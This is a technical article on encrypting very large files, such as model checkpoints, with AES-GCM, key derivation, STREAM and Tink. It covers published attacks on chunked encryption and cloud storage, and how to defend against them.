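A program can use a key derivation function to compute each message's key from a long-lived key and a random value. This is less work than generating and storing a separate random key for every message. Anyone who has both inputs can recompute the key, but the random value alone is not enough, so it can be stored openly beside the ciphertext.

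AWS Key Management Service (KMS), which holds encryption keys for Amazon's cloud customers, works this way. When a customer asks it to encrypt something:

1. KMS chooses a random 128-bit value, N.
2. It computes a 256-bit derived key by applying HMAC-SHA256, a keyed hash function, to the customer's key and a short input that contains N.
3. It chooses a random 96-bit nonce and encrypts the data with AES-GCM under the derived key.
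4. It returns N, the nonce, the ciphertext and the tag together.

A harmful repeat now requires both N and the nonce, 224 random bits in total, to be the same. The chance of one after q requests is about q²/2²²⁵, so a customer could make about 2⁹⁶ requests before the chance reached 2⁻³². If only N repeats, two messages share a derived key but have different nonces, which is safe. The total amount of data isn't a concern either, because KMS accepts at most 4 KB per request.

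With that limit, sending a 1 TiB checkpoint directly through KMS would take 2²⁸ requests, which is impractical. A program would normally encrypt the weights locally with a data key and use KMS only to protect that key.

The AWS Encryption SDK is a library that encrypts data on the user's machine before it is stored. By default, it derives a new key for each message from the data key and a random 256-bit value. It splits the message into 4 KB frames and encrypts each with AES-GCM, using the frame's number as the nonce. With random nonces, frames this small would reach a key's limit after 16 checkpoints of 1 TiB. The SDK avoids this because frame numbers don't repeat within a message and each message has its own key.

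The frame number must be below 2³², so at the default frame size one derived key encrypts at most 16 TiB. The advantage is about 2⁻⁴⁹, well within AWS's limit. Users can choose frames of up to about 4 GiB. AWS warns that larger frames could take the total data encrypted beyond its conservative limits, though not beyond NIST's. The formula gives an advantage of up to one in 512 in that case.

Key derivation fails if the input repeats. A program might derive the key from the checkpoint's name and number the segments from zero. If training restarted and saved a different checkpoint under the same name, the program would repeat every key and nonce. NIST requires strong assurance that no outsider can make a deterministic key generator repeat its inputs. Using a fresh random value to derive the key for each encryption attempt avoids the problem, including when a job restarts after a crash.

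### Variants of AES-GCM with longer nonces

Several designs build key derivation into the cipher, so a program can choose one long random nonce without managing derived keys itself.

Valsorda's *XAES-256-GCM* describes a cipher with a 256-bit key and a 192-bit nonce. It uses half of the nonce to derive a key for ordinary AES-GCM and the other half as the AES-GCM nonce. Valsorda designed it to be easy to build on existing libraries and to comply with FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Considering only nonces, it allows 2⁸⁰ messages at a collision risk of 2⁻³². For 1 MiB segments, the multi-key formula gives a limit nearer 2⁶³ because of the total amount of data, which is still enough for trillions of checkpoints.

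The password manager Bitwarden includes XAES-256-GCM in its code. Bitwarden's *Module xaes_256_gcm* notes that the scheme doesn't tolerate repeated nonces and lacks key commitment, the property that a ciphertext can't be opened under two different keys.

DNDK-GCM, from Shay Gueron of the University of Haifa and Meta, also has a 192-bit nonce in its main form, but divides it differently:

1. The first 15 bytes of the nonce, plus a byte for settings and a small counter, form a block. AES encrypts three versions of this block under the main key, with the counter at 0, 1 and 2.
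2. XORing the first output with each of the other two gives the two halves of a 256-bit derived key.
3. The remaining 9 bytes of the nonce, padded with 3 zero bytes, become the nonce for AES-GCM under the derived key.

The XOR in the second step makes derived keys harder to distinguish from random ones. The attacker's advantage at this stage grows in proportion to the number of messages rather than to the square of that number. Two more AES operations produce an optional 32-byte value for key commitment.

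Gueron's draft allows up to 2⁶⁴ messages under one main key. Its summary also limits the total data to 2⁶⁴ bytes, but its section on usage limits gives 2⁶⁴ blocks, which is 16 times as much. Even the lower limit would cover about 17 million of the example checkpoints. Each message needs three or five extra AES operations, plus setting up the new key. A 1 MiB segment already needs more than 65,000 AES operations, so the difference would be hard to measure.

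XAES-256-GCM and DNDK-GCM both pass each message to ordinary AES-GCM, so neither can encrypt more than 2³⁶ − 32 bytes per message. In *Announcing AES-GEM (AES with Galois Extended Mode)*, the security company Trail of Bits proposes a mode that also raises this limit, and points out that splitting long messages to fit AES-GCM uses up nonces faster. The 256-bit version of AES-GEM has a 256-bit nonce. It uses the first 192 bits to derive a key and joins the other 64 to a 64-bit counter, which allows messages of up to 2⁶¹ − 1 bytes.

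A counter that long doesn't remove the limit on how much data one key can safely encrypt, because AES still has 16-byte blocks. Trail of Bits considers one possible solution, deriving a new key every 2³⁶ bytes within the message. For a 1 TB message, this and the other additions would take 37 extra AES operations and 17 key setups in total. But when the company announced AES-GEM in 2024, it had not settled this part of the design and said the cipher was not ready for production use.

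| | Nonce | Longest message | Messages per key | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES-GCM, random nonces | 96 bits | 2³⁶ − 32 bytes | 2³² | NIST standard |
| XAES-256-GCM | 192 bits | 2³⁶ − 32 bytes | 2⁸⁰, counting nonce collisions only | Published specification |
| DNDK-GCM | 192 bits | 2³⁶ − 32 bytes | 2⁶⁴ | Internet-Draft |
| AES-256-GEM | 256 bits | 2⁶¹ − 1 bytes | Not specified | Early proposal |

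### NIST's revision of the standard

NIST is revising its 2007 standard, partly because of the cap of 2³² encryptions. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reported that participants at two workshops had called the cap a significant problem. One solution it suggested was a version of GCM for a block cipher with 256-bit blocks, which would leave room for longer nonces. The other was to approve a method of deriving keys and nonces, such as XAES-256-GCM or DNDK-GCM. NIST expected key derivation to be quicker to approve and deploy.

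Ericsson supported key derivation and asked for a general method that would work with any approved cipher. It argued in its comments that a cipher built this way from approved parts already complies with NIST's standards. If so, implementers can use one without waiting for the revision.

NIST's second call, in June 2026, focuses on the wider block cipher and has no questions about key derivation. It proposes wGCM, which would use Rijndael-256, a relative of AES with 32-byte blocks. The default nonce would be 192 bits long, with a 64-bit block counter. NIST asks whether 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key would be enough. It puts the chance that any two random nonces would match within that limit at no more than 2⁻⁶⁴.

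With 256-bit blocks, the limit on total data would practically disappear. If the formula for AES carries over to that block size, the example checkpoint would give an attacker an advantage of about 2⁻¹⁸⁷, compared with 2⁻⁵⁷ for AES. The longer counter would also let the whole checkpoint fit in one message, but a single tag would still cover all of it.

The forgery risk is harder to settle because it grows with message length. Ericsson warned in 2025 that a longer counter would make forgery much more likely, and it opposed extending GCM to any new block cipher. NIST is now asking whether wGCM should have tags of 128, 192 or 256 bits. It is also considering two hash functions, one of which would work on 256-bit blocks. The other would run two copies of GHASH with separate keys, which would be faster but need much lower limits on message length, total data and encryptions per key.

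The revision will also change ordinary GCM by removing tags shorter than 96 bits, including the 64-bit tags that would allow only eight loads of the example checkpoint.

NIST issued the June call without a draft of the standard, and its page still had no draft to download after comments closed on 31 July 2026. NIST seems to have announced nothing further by early December.

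## How encrypting a file in separate chunks can fail

The obvious way to encrypt a file too long for AES-GCM is to split it into chunks, encrypt each under the same key with its own random nonce, and store the results in order. With 1 MiB chunks, the 1 TiB checkpoint becomes about a million chunks and grows by 28 MiB, because each chunk needs a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag. A program reads the file one chunk at a time, checks each chunk's tag before passing on the plaintext, and stops at the end of the file.

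Encrypting each chunk separately keeps the weights secret, and any change inside a chunk makes that chunk's tag fail verification. But the tag doesn't depend on which file the chunk came from, where it was in that file, or how many other chunks there were. Hoang and Shen (2020), in *Security of Streaming Encryption in Google's Tink Library*, warn that an attacker can drop or reorder the pieces without detection. RustCrypto's *AEAD-STREAM*, the documentation for a Rust encryption library, describes reordering and truncation attacks as common in naive designs.

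The attacker only moves, copies or removes chunks that the owner encrypted, and doesn't forge any. The 2⁻¹¹¹ bound on forging a 1 MiB segment therefore doesn't protect against this attack, and a company that monitors for failed tag checks will see none.

### Six attacks on a six-chunk file

Suppose files A and B are encrypted under the same key, A as chunks A1 to A6 and B as chunks B1 to B6. The attacker has kept a copy of an older version of A.

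| Attack | Chunks in storage | What the reader gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation | A1 A2 A3 A4 | A shorter file that seems to end normally |
| Deletion | A1 A2 A4 A5 A6 | A shorter file, with everything after A2 moved forward |
| Duplication | A1 A2 A3 A3 A4 A5 A6 | A longer file, with everything after the copy moved back |
| Reordering | A1 A5 A3 A4 A2 A6 | A file of the right length with two pieces exchanged |
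| Splicing | A1 A2 B3 A4 A5 A6 | A file of the right length with a piece of B in it |
| Rollback | A1 A2 old A3 A4 A5 A6 | A file of the right length with one piece out of date |

Every tag is valid, so the reader reports success each time. An attacker can also combine these changes, for example by deleting A3 and storing A2 twice, which keeps the file at its original length. If the attacker removes all six chunks, a simple reader returns an empty file and no error.

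The attacker can't cut the file in the middle of a chunk without making the last tag fail. Moving the final chunk, A6, is also usually impossible because it is usually shorter than the others, so a program that reads fixed-size chunks would split the file at the wrong points if A6 appeared anywhere but at the end.

### Effects on model weights

The published attacks of this kind, covered below, targeted ordinary files in cloud storage. The effects on model weights described here are inferences from the file format, not demonstrated results.

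A safetensors header contains no checksum, so a loader will accept any bytes of the right length as weights.

Many layers of a language model have the same shape, which makes them easy to swap. Suppose a model stores its layers one after another, each with several BF16 matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers and two vectors of 8,192 numbers. Each matrix takes up 128 MiB and the two vectors together take up 32 KiB, so a layer's size is a multiple of 4 KiB but not of 1 MiB. With 4 KiB chunks, an attacker could swap two neighbouring layers exactly, except for at most one chunk at each end. With 1 MiB chunks, the weights would land 32 KiB, or two matrix rows, away from their proper place.

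The model would load in both cases. If the rows were out of place, it would probably work so badly that someone would notice. If two whole layers were swapped, it might still write fluent text but make more mistakes, which users could take for an ordinary weakness of the model.

Mixing chunks from two versions of a model is even easier. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally keeps the same tensor names, shapes and number types, so both versions have the same header and store every weight at the same position. If an attacker replaces chunk 500 with chunk 500 from an older version, the old weights take the exact positions of the corresponding new ones, whatever the chunk size.

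Suppose a company trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and encrypts the new version under the same key as the old one. Someone with write access to the storage could put back the old chunks for some or all layers without knowing any of the weights. Fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so a mixture of old and new chunks would probably run normally, but it might have lost some of its training to refuse.

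Truncation is easier to notice because the length of a safetensors file in bytes should be exactly 8 + N + the largest END offset, where N is the length of the header. A loader that compares this with the actual length will reject a truncated file. The check works only if the attacker can't change the header, but a tool might leave the header unencrypted so that programs can find tensors quickly. An attacker could then remove the last few tensors from the header along with their chunks. A program that knows which tensors the model needs would still notice that some were missing, but it wouldn't notice if the attacker swapped the offsets of two tensors of the same shape, which requires no change to the chunks.

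An attacker could similarly edit an unencrypted index file to point to a shard left over from an older version. Encrypting the header as an ordinary chunk prevents editing, but the attacker can still replace it with the header of another file encrypted under the same key.

### Partial repairs

The simplest fix is to put each chunk's number in its associated data. The reader counts the chunks and supplies the number it expects, so the tag check fails if a chunk is in the wrong place. This stops reordering, duplication, and deletion, except when the deleted chunks are the last ones. But B3 and the old A3 are also numbered 3, so either can still replace A3. The fix therefore doesn't prevent the mixing of versions, which is probably the most dangerous of these attacks for model weights.

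A header that records the total number of chunks can reveal truncation, but only if the program authenticates it. Otherwise an attacker can remove two of six chunks and change the count from 6 to 4. Even one unprotected byte can let an attacker shorten a file. In *HMAC2 including modulo?*, Phil told the developer of a file encryption program that the integrity check didn't cover a byte that helps set the length of the decrypted file. By changing it, an attacker could cut up to 15 extra bytes off the end. The developer agreed that this was a bug.

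Encrypting the header under the same key isn't enough either, because an attacker can substitute the header from a genuine four-chunk file. Including the chunk count in every chunk's associated data prevents this, but the program must then know the file's length before it encrypts the first chunk. The count also doesn't prevent an attacker from reordering the chunks.

Marking the last chunk also reveals truncation, and the program doesn't need to know the length in advance. *Random-Access AEAD for Fast Lightweight Online Encryption*, by Fábrega, Len and colleagues, explains that formal definitions of segmented encryption treat the last segment separately because an attacker could otherwise trick the recipient into closing the stream early. The paper adds that truncation has led to vulnerabilities in various other settings.

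A file identifier in the associated data ties each chunk to one file, so B3 can no longer replace A3 undetected. If the identifier is the file's name, A3 from an older version of the file still can, because the name is the same. Using a new random identifier for each encryption of the file prevents both substitutions. It doesn't prevent truncation or reordering, because all the chunks of one version share the identifier.

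A separate key for each file has much the same effect. A chunk from another file fails its tag check, and so does a chunk from an older version if each version has a new key. The attacker can still truncate or rearrange a file, because its chunks share a key.

A hash of the whole plaintext catches all six attacks, but the reader can check it only at the end, as with a single tag for the whole file. An unencrypted hash also reveals something about the data. According to the Go Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Report* (2022), Amazon's S3 encryption library for Go sent one along with the ciphertext, and anyone who could read it could test guesses at the content. AWS now blocks this field, although older versions of the library still send it. Nobody could guess a trillion private weights, but an attacker could use a hash like this to check whether a company was storing an unmodified copy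 of a public model.

The table below covers the best version of each repair: a count in every chunk's associated data, a new random identifier or key for each version, and an encrypted hash that the reader checks before using any weights. "Yes" means that the reader detects the attack. For splicing, the attacker takes a chunk from another file with the same number of chunks and puts it in the same position.

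| Attack | Chunk number | Total count | File identifier | Plaintext hash | Key per file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deletion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Duplication | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deleting one chunk and repeating another | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reordering | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Splicing | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
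| Rollback of one chunk | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rollback of the whole file | No | No | No | No | No |

A chunk number, a chunk count and a random file identifier together prevent all of these failures except rollback, where an attacker replaces the whole file with an older version. The STREAM construction achieves the same by putting a segment number and a flag marking the final segment in each nonce.

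None of the repairs detects an older file that still has its own header, identifier, hash and encrypted key, because that file is valid. To detect it, the reader needs a separate source, such as a signed list, that shows which version is current.

### Failures in cloud storage

*End-to-End Encrypted Cloud Storage in the Wild* (Hofmann and Truong, 2024) examines five services that promise end-to-end encryption, in which users hold the keys and the provider can't read their files. The services were Sync, pCloud, Icedrive, Seafile and Tresorit, which together had more than 22 million users. Hofmann and Truong assumed that the attacker controlled the server, as a storage provider holding a company's encrypted weights would. They found severe flaws in every service except Tresorit, and their attacks worked against the latest software versions as of April 2024.

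In Seafile and Icedrive, nothing ties the chunks of a file together, so the server can reorder or remove them. Seafile splits files so that it can store repeated pieces only once, while Icedrive uses chunks of a few megabytes. Both encrypt in CBC mode, which produces no authentication tag, so the server can also alter the data inside a chunk. Both also reuse the same key and starting value for every chunk of a file, so two chunks that begin with the same 16 bytes also begin with the same ciphertext.

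pCloud, the largest of the five with over 19 million users, did try to bind the pieces together. Its client works as follows:

1. It splits the file into sectors of 4,096 bytes and produces a tag for each.
2. It computes a keyed hash over each group of up to 128 tags.
3. It does the same with the results, layer by layer, until a single value is left at the top.

This structure is called a Merkle tree, and its top value depends on every sector. The client stores the whole tree on the server and checks it when downloading the file. Hofmann and Truong noticed that any branch of the tree is also a valid tree, so the server can send just one branch and the sectors below it, and the client will decrypt them without an error.

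The 1 TiB checkpoint would have exactly 128⁴ sectors, so its tree would have 128 main branches covering 8 GiB each. With the same attack, a server could send only the first branch and pass off its 8 GiB as the complete file. Including the number of sectors when calculating the top value should prevent this.

Sync encrypts each file with AES-GCM under a new key, but its server can swap the names of two files because nothing ties a name to the file's contents. Servers for pCloud, Icedrive and Seafile can do this too. If a company stored the example checkpoint this way, swapping shards 3 and 7 would probably cause an error, since each safetensors header lists the tensors in its own shard, but replacing shard 3 with an older version of itself probably wouldn't. Tresorit avoids the problem by storing the names and keys of each folder's files together in one encrypted file.

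Icedrive decided not to address the findings, and Seafile replied that the integrity of stored files was outside the scope of its design. Sync and pCloud had not answered by September 2024, more than four months after Hofmann and Truong first wrote to them.

### A partly repaired format

Cryptomator encrypts files on the user's computer before a cloud service stores them. Its *Vault Cryptography* describes a format that is much closer to sound. The program splits each file into 32 KiB chunks and encrypts them with AES-GCM, using random nonces and a separate key for each file. The associated data contains the chunk's number and the random nonce from the file's header, which identifies the file. The 1 TiB checkpoint would need about 34 million chunks and less than 1 GB of extra storage, with a 2⁻⁴⁷ chance of a repeated nonce.

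These measures stop reordering and splicing. But the format has no chunk count and doesn't mark the last chunk, so a file cut off at a chunk boundary should still decrypt without an error. This is an inference from the documentation, not a published attack. Eight encrypted bytes in the header once held the file size, which could have revealed a truncated file, but Cryptomator now fills them with a constant.

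Cryptomator has a different weakness. Its *Security Target* states that someone with write access to the storage could swap the encrypted names of two files in the same directory without detection. The developers consider the risk low and say that binding names to contents would slow the program down significantly, especially on mobile devices and remote storage. Cybersecurity Help's *Insufficient verification of data authenticity in Cryptomator* (2025) tells users to install an update, but this seems to be a mistake, since the developers list the problem as an accepted risk.

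The risk is higher for model weights than for holiday photos, where it may be low. If a directory contained the current and previous versions of a model under different names, an attacker could swap the names, and every program that requested the current version would load the old one.

### When the repair itself is faulty

ownCloud, a program for running a private cloud storage server, went through several of these repairs in 2016. Its encryption module, meant for servers that keep their files on untrusted storage, had no authentication at first. The first proposed fix authenticated each block of 8,192 bytes separately, so an attacker could still swap or remove blocks. The second added a block counter and protection against older versions.

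Nextcloud, which grew out of ownCloud's code, had all of these protections but implemented them incorrectly. Its module divides a file into blocks of 6,072 bytes and computes a separate authentication key for each by joining a secret, the file's version number, the block's position and the letter "a" into one string and hashing it. For the last block, it also adds the word "end" to the string.

yahe (2019), in *Nextcloud*, a report submitted through the bug bounty site HackerOne, showed that the joined string is ambiguous. Version 1 and position 10 give "110", but so do version 11 and position 0. The versions of a file also share an encryption key, so block 10 of version 1 passes as block 0 of version 11.

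To demonstrate this, yahe uploaded a file with ten blocks of the letter A followed by a block of the letter B, and edited the end of the file until it reached version 11. yahe then copied the block of Bs from the saved first version over the first block of the current version. The altered file passed Nextcloud's integrity check, and Nextcloud delivered it. NVD's *CVE-2020-8133 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the flaw in Nextcloud Server 19.0.1.

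The same mistake would be easy to make when labelling weight chunks, and it would be worse in a larger file. For example, chunk 2345 of version 1 would have the same label as chunk 345 of version 12. With a million chunks per version and one key for all versions, an attacker could replace any of the first 100,000 chunks of version 12 with a chunk from version 1. Writing each number in a fixed number of bytes, as Cryptomator does with its chunk numbers, removes the ambiguity.

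*Cryptographic Vulnerabilities and Other Shortcomings of the Nextcloud Server Side Encryption* (Niehage, 2020) links this flaw and three others to the same module, and warns of a high risk that ownCloud still has some of them. One of the other three, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2020-8150* (2020), let an attacker downgrade Nextcloud to a weaker encryption scheme and so break the integrity of encrypted files. Repairing a file format therefore offers little protection while the software that reads the files still accepts the old format.

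Retiring an old format can take a long time. Hofmann and Truong cite an estimate that MEGA, another encrypted storage service, would need more than half a year at its peak bandwidth to re-encrypt its 1,000 petabytes. A company with a few hundred checkpoints could finish much sooner. It would have to re-encrypt every backup too, and then make its loaders reject the old format, because an attacker who kept copies of the old files could put them back.

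## Encrypting in order with STREAM and Tink

STREAM, which Hoang and colleagues published in 2015, encrypts a file in segments so that an attacker can't cut it short, rearrange it or mix it with another file. It puts each segment's position and an end-of-file marker in the nonce, so neither has to go in the associated data. It works with any authenticated cipher whose nonce is long enough to hold both.

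The nonce for each segment joins three values:

- N, the file nonce, must be different for every file under one key.
- i is the segment's number, counting from 1.
- The final flag is 1 for the last segment and 0 for all the others.

In pseudocode, with plaintext segments M1 to Mm and ciphertext segments C1 to Cm:

```
encrypt(K, N, M1 ... Mm):
    for i = 1 to m:
        flag = 1 if i = m, otherwise 0
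        Ci = cipher_encrypt(key K, nonce (N, i, flag), Mi)
    write N, C1 ... Cm

decrypt(K, N, C1 ... Cm):
    for i = 1 to m:
        flag = 1 if the file ends after Ci, otherwise 0
        Mi = cipher_decrypt(key K, nonce (N, i, flag), Ci)
        if the tag is wrong: stop and report an error
        release Mi
    report that the file is complete
```

The file stores N once, and the reader works out the rest of each nonce by counting. For the 1 TiB checkpoint in 1 MiB segments, this saves 12 MiB compared with storing a random nonce for every segment.

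The segments don't depend on one another, so several machines can encrypt different parts of a file at the same time if they agree on N and the numbering. Because the flag marks the last segment, a program that doesn't know the file's length in advance has to hold back each segment until it sees whether more data follows.

When Hoang and colleagues wrote their paper, Netflix was already encrypting each segment of a film under a separate nonce and putting the segment's position in the associated data. STREAM is similar, but it needs only one new nonce per film and gives the cipher slightly less data to authenticate.

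### Why a moved segment fails its check

The reader decrypts each segment with the nonce for the position where it found the segment. If an attacker has moved the segment, this nonce differs from the one the owner used to encrypt it. The table applies this to the six-segment file A, where B is another file encrypted under the same key. It also includes an attack that appends data after the genuine end of A.

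| Attack | First segment to fail | Owner's nonce | Reader's nonce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation after A4 | A4 | (N, 4, 0) | (N, 4, 1) |
| Deletion of A3 | A4 | (N, 4, 0) | (N, 3, 0) |
| Duplication of A3 | Second A3 | (N, 3, 0) | (N, 4, 0) |
| Swapping A2 and A5 | A5 | (N, 5, 0) | (N, 2, 0) |
| Splicing in B3 | B3 | (N of B, 3, 0) | (N, 3, 0) |
| Rollback of A3 | Old A3 | (old N, 3, 0) | (N, 3, 0) |
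| Adding a segment after A6 | A6 | (N, 6, 1) | (N, 6, 0) |

With AES-GCM and full 16-byte tags, these checks always fail, not just with high probability. Moving a segment doesn't change its GHASH value, but a different nonce always changes the mask on the tag, because AES never encrypts two different blocks to the same result under one key.

An attacker can still replace the whole file with an older version, because the old file contains its own N and every nonce matches. An attacker might also delete every segment. To prevent this, a format should store an empty file as one empty segment with the final flag set, so a reader can reject a file with no segments.

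### Why STREAM is as secure as its cipher

Hoang and colleagues proved that breaking STREAM is at least as hard as breaking the cipher inside it. Hoang and Shen later extended the proof to attackers who target many keys at once and to readers who open segments out of order. Their argument assumes an attacker who can break STREAM and uses that attacker to build a second one that breaks the cipher.

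1. Alice asks for the encryption of segment i of a file with nonce N. Bob asks for the encryption of the same data under the cipher nonce (N, i, flag), gives Alice the answer and writes it down.
2. Alice submits an altered file for decryption. Bob goes through its segments in turn. If his notes show the same ciphertext under the same nonce, he accepts the segment. If not, he submits it as an attempted forgery against the cipher.
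3. Alice finally says whether she thinks she has been seeing real ciphertexts or random bytes. Bob gives the same answer.

This works for two reasons. Bob never repeats a cipher nonce as long as Alice never repeats a file nonce, because no two segments have the same N, i and flag. And an altered file must contain at least one segment that isn't in Bob's notes for that position and flag, since otherwise it would be a genuine file. If Alice gets an altered file accepted, Bob has therefore forged a message under the cipher itself. The result is an exact equality:

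advantage against STREAM = advantage against the cipher

Despite the equality, each segment counts as a separate message because Bob makes one encryption request per segment. The usage limits for AES-GCM therefore apply to the total number of segments. For the 1 TiB checkpoint, the advantage from the total amount of data is still about 2⁻⁵⁷. An altered copy with 1 MiB segments counts as up to 2²⁰ forgery attempts, which raises the bound on a successful forgery from 2⁻¹¹¹ to 2⁻⁹¹.

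The proof also assumes that segment numbers never run out. If the counter wrapped around, nonces would repeat within the file, so software must reject any file with more segments than the counter can number.

### Using segments before the file is complete

Every segment has a full tag, so the recipient can act on it as soon as it arrives. Hoang and colleagues calculate that 16-byte tags add less than 2% to the size of 1 KB segments, and for 1 MiB segments the increase is about 0.0015%. A loader that would need a 17 GB buffer for a shard with a single tag needs only 1 MiB with STREAM.

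After checking some segments, the reader has the authentic beginning of one file but no evidence that the rest exists. It can safely do anything that would cause no harm if the file turned out to be incomplete. For example, a loader can parse the safetensors header, copy weights to a GPU or write them to a temporary file. It should wait for the final flag before it runs the model, reports a successful download, replaces the previous version or deletes the original.

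An interrupted download is also easier to resume. If the connection breaks after 700,000 segments, the reader can keep the segments it has checked and request segment 700,001, because it can compute that segment's nonce without reprocessing the earlier ones.

### Repeating a file nonce

If two different files are encrypted with the same key and the same N, segments at the same position share a nonce, except for the final segments when the files differ in length. With AES-GCM, a job that restarts with an old N therefore exposes the XOR of nearly all of the two checkpoints and lets an attacker find H and forge segments.

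A cipher that tolerates repeated nonces, such as AES-GCM-SIV, would prevent most of this damage. But segment 3 of the first file and segment 3 of the second would still have the same nonce, so an attacker could swap them and both would pass authentication.

Hoang and colleagues designed a second construction, CHAIN, that makes such exchanges fail. CHAIN uses a cipher that tolerates repeated nonces. It XORs the first bits of each segment's plaintext with the first bits of its ciphertext and uses the result as the next segment's nonce. Each segment therefore depends on all the earlier ones, so a program has to process them in order. The 2015 conference paper's version of CHAIN had an error that allowed an attack, which the 2018 version of the paper corrects.

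Even CHAIN can't make repeated nonces safe in general. They remain unsafe if an attacker can choose text that appears just before a secret and have the result encrypted many times under one nonce.

1. The attacker chooses text that fills a segment except for its last byte, so that the first byte of the secret completes the segment, and notes the ciphertext.
2. The attacker then submits the same text followed by each of the 256 possible bytes. The one that produces the same ciphertext segment is the first byte of the secret.
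3. The attacker shortens the text by one byte and repeats the process for the next byte of the secret.

This takes about 256 encryptions for each byte. Nobody could recover a terabyte of weights this way, but someone might recover an access token from a file's metadata. Hoang and colleagues concluded that no definition of this kind of encryption can meaningfully tolerate repeated nonces. They therefore require unique file nonces, and STREAM has no security guarantees without them.

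### Too little room for a random file nonce

The simplest way to get unique file nonces is to choose them at random, but AES-GCM's 12-byte nonce has little room for a random value. A practical layout uses 4 bytes for the segment number and 1 for the flag, which leaves 7 bytes (56 bits) for the file nonce N.

For k files under one key, the chance that two random 56-bit values match is about k²/2⁵⁷, which reaches NIST's limit of 2⁻³² after 5,793 files. A company that saved the 16-shard checkpoint every hour would reach that number in 15 days. A match would also do more damage than a repeated nonce among separately encrypted chunks, because it would affect two whole files rather than one pair of chunks.

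Hoang and colleagues didn't expect this to be a problem. Their example split the 15-byte nonce of a cipher such as OCB into 8 bytes for N, 6 for the segment number and 1 for the flag. They also expected people to use most keys for one file, or at most a few.

Counting the files would work, since 7 bytes can number 2⁵⁶ of them. But Hoang and Shen point out that a device that restarts often may reset its counter, and that sharing one counter among busy servers may be impractical.

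A tighter layout, with a 20-bit segment number and a 1-bit flag, would leave 75 bits for N, enough for about 4.2 million files at the same risk. But no file could then have more than 2²⁰ segments, so with 1 MiB segments the maximum file size would be 1 TiB, the size of the checkpoint.

Another solution is to use a cipher with a longer nonce. RustCrypto's STREAM implementation is generic, so a program isn't tied to AES-GCM. A 24-byte nonce would leave 19 bytes for N, enough for about 2⁶⁰ random values. If the cipher is XAES-256-GCM, the first 12 of those bytes help derive a key and the other 7 become part of an ordinary AES-GCM nonce. Google's cryptography library, Tink, uses a very similar solution.

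### Tink's file format

Tink gives every file a derived key of its own. Two files can then have the same 7-byte value without harm, because their keys are different. Google specifies the main version, AES-GCM-HKDF, as follows:

1. Choose a random salt, 16 or 32 bytes long to match the length of the derived key, and a random 7-byte nonce prefix.
2. Compute the derived key with HKDF, a standard key derivation function. Its inputs are the main key, the salt and the associated data for the file.
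3. Split the plaintext into segments and number them from 0.
4. Encrypt each segment with AES-GCM under the derived key. The nonce is the 7-byte prefix, the segment number in 4 bytes and a final byte that is 1 for the last segment and 0 otherwise.
5. Write the header, then the encrypted segments in order.

The resulting file looks like this, where Z is the chosen segment size, including the tag:

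| Part | Length in bytes |
| --- | --- |
| Length of the header (24 or 40) | 1 |
| Salt | 16 or 32 |
| Nonce prefix | 7 |
| Segment 0, with its tag | Z minus the header |
| Segments 1, 2 and so on, each with its tag | Z |
| Last segment, with its tag | Up to Z |

The file starts with the header, and segment 0 is shorter so that the two together take up exactly Z bytes. Each later segment i therefore starts at byte i × Z of the file.

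Tink uses the associated data only to derive the key, and doesn't store it in the file or pass it to AES-GCM. A company could use the model's name, version and shard number, such as "model X, version 12, shard 3". A reader who supplied "version 12" for a file from version 11 would derive the wrong key, and every segment would fail authentication. As long as readers know from elsewhere which version is current, they can detect when someone has replaced a whole file with an older version, which STREAM alone can't detect.

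Segmented encryption of this kind prevents an attacker from rolling back single segments, because changing a file means re-encrypting all of it. Google's overview says that this prevents rollback attacks, but an attacker can still restore a complete old file if the associated data is the same for every version.

Replacing segment 500 with new data under the same derived key would reuse its nonce, so changing any segment requires re-encrypting the whole file. If a company fine-tunes one layer of the 1 TiB checkpoint, it has to encrypt all of it again with a new salt and nonce prefix.

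Google also warns that Tink's implementations may not be safe in programs that fork, or split into two running copies. If a program forked while writing a file, both copies would hold the same derived key, prefix and segment number. If they then wrote different data, they would repeat nonces. Training programs often start worker processes by forking, so it is safest to encrypt in a separate process that doesn't fork.

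### Errors at the end of a file

The final flag protects against truncation only if the program that reads the file handles errors properly. If an attacker removes everything after segment 9 of a Tink file, the library tries to decrypt segment 9 as the last segment, tag verification fails, and the library returns an error. A careless program that reads in a loop might treat any error as the end of the file and keep segments 0 to 8 as the complete plaintext.

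According to Google's specification, reaching the end of a file and failing to decrypt it may both produce an error, and a program that ignores the difference lets an attacker shorten the file. A good test is to cut an encrypted shard at a segment boundary and confirm that the loader rejects it.

A program that reads only the start of a file, or only a few tensors from the middle, never checks the flag. Tink deliberately allows these partial reads.

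### Segment sizes and the largest possible file

Tink's predefined key types use segments of either 4,096 or 1,048,576 bytes (Google, 2019). Users can set other sizes up to 2³¹ − 1 bytes, so no segment can come near AES-GCM's limit of 2³⁶ − 32 bytes. In *I want to encrypt large files or data streams*, Google recommends AES128_GCM_HKDF_1MB for most files, which has 1 MiB segments and 128-bit derived keys.

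The segment number has 32 bits, so a file can have at most 2³² segments, and Tink does not encrypt anything longer. The maximum size of an encrypted file is therefore 2³² times the segment size.

| | 4 KiB segments | 1 MiB segments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest encrypted file | 16 TiB | 4 PiB |
| Part of that taken up by tags | 64 GiB | 64 GiB |
| Advantage from the total data in such a file | 2⁻⁴⁹ | 2⁻³³ |
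| Segments in the 1 TiB checkpoint | 269,488,145 | 1,048,593 |
| Extra storage for the 1 TiB checkpoint | 4.3 GB | 16.8 MB |

Either segment size is large enough for the example checkpoint, which would use about 6% of the available segment numbers at 4 KiB and 0.02% at 1 MiB. Even for the largest possible file, the risk stays below the 2⁻³² that AWS accepts for the data under one key.

The segment counts are slightly higher than 2²⁸ and 2²⁰ because the tag comes out of the segment size. With 1 MiB segments and a 32-byte salt, segment 0 holds 1,048,520 bytes of plaintext, each later segment holds 1,048,560, and the last segment of the checkpoint holds the remaining 296. The encrypted file should be 16,777,528 bytes larger than the original, which anyone testing an implementation can check.

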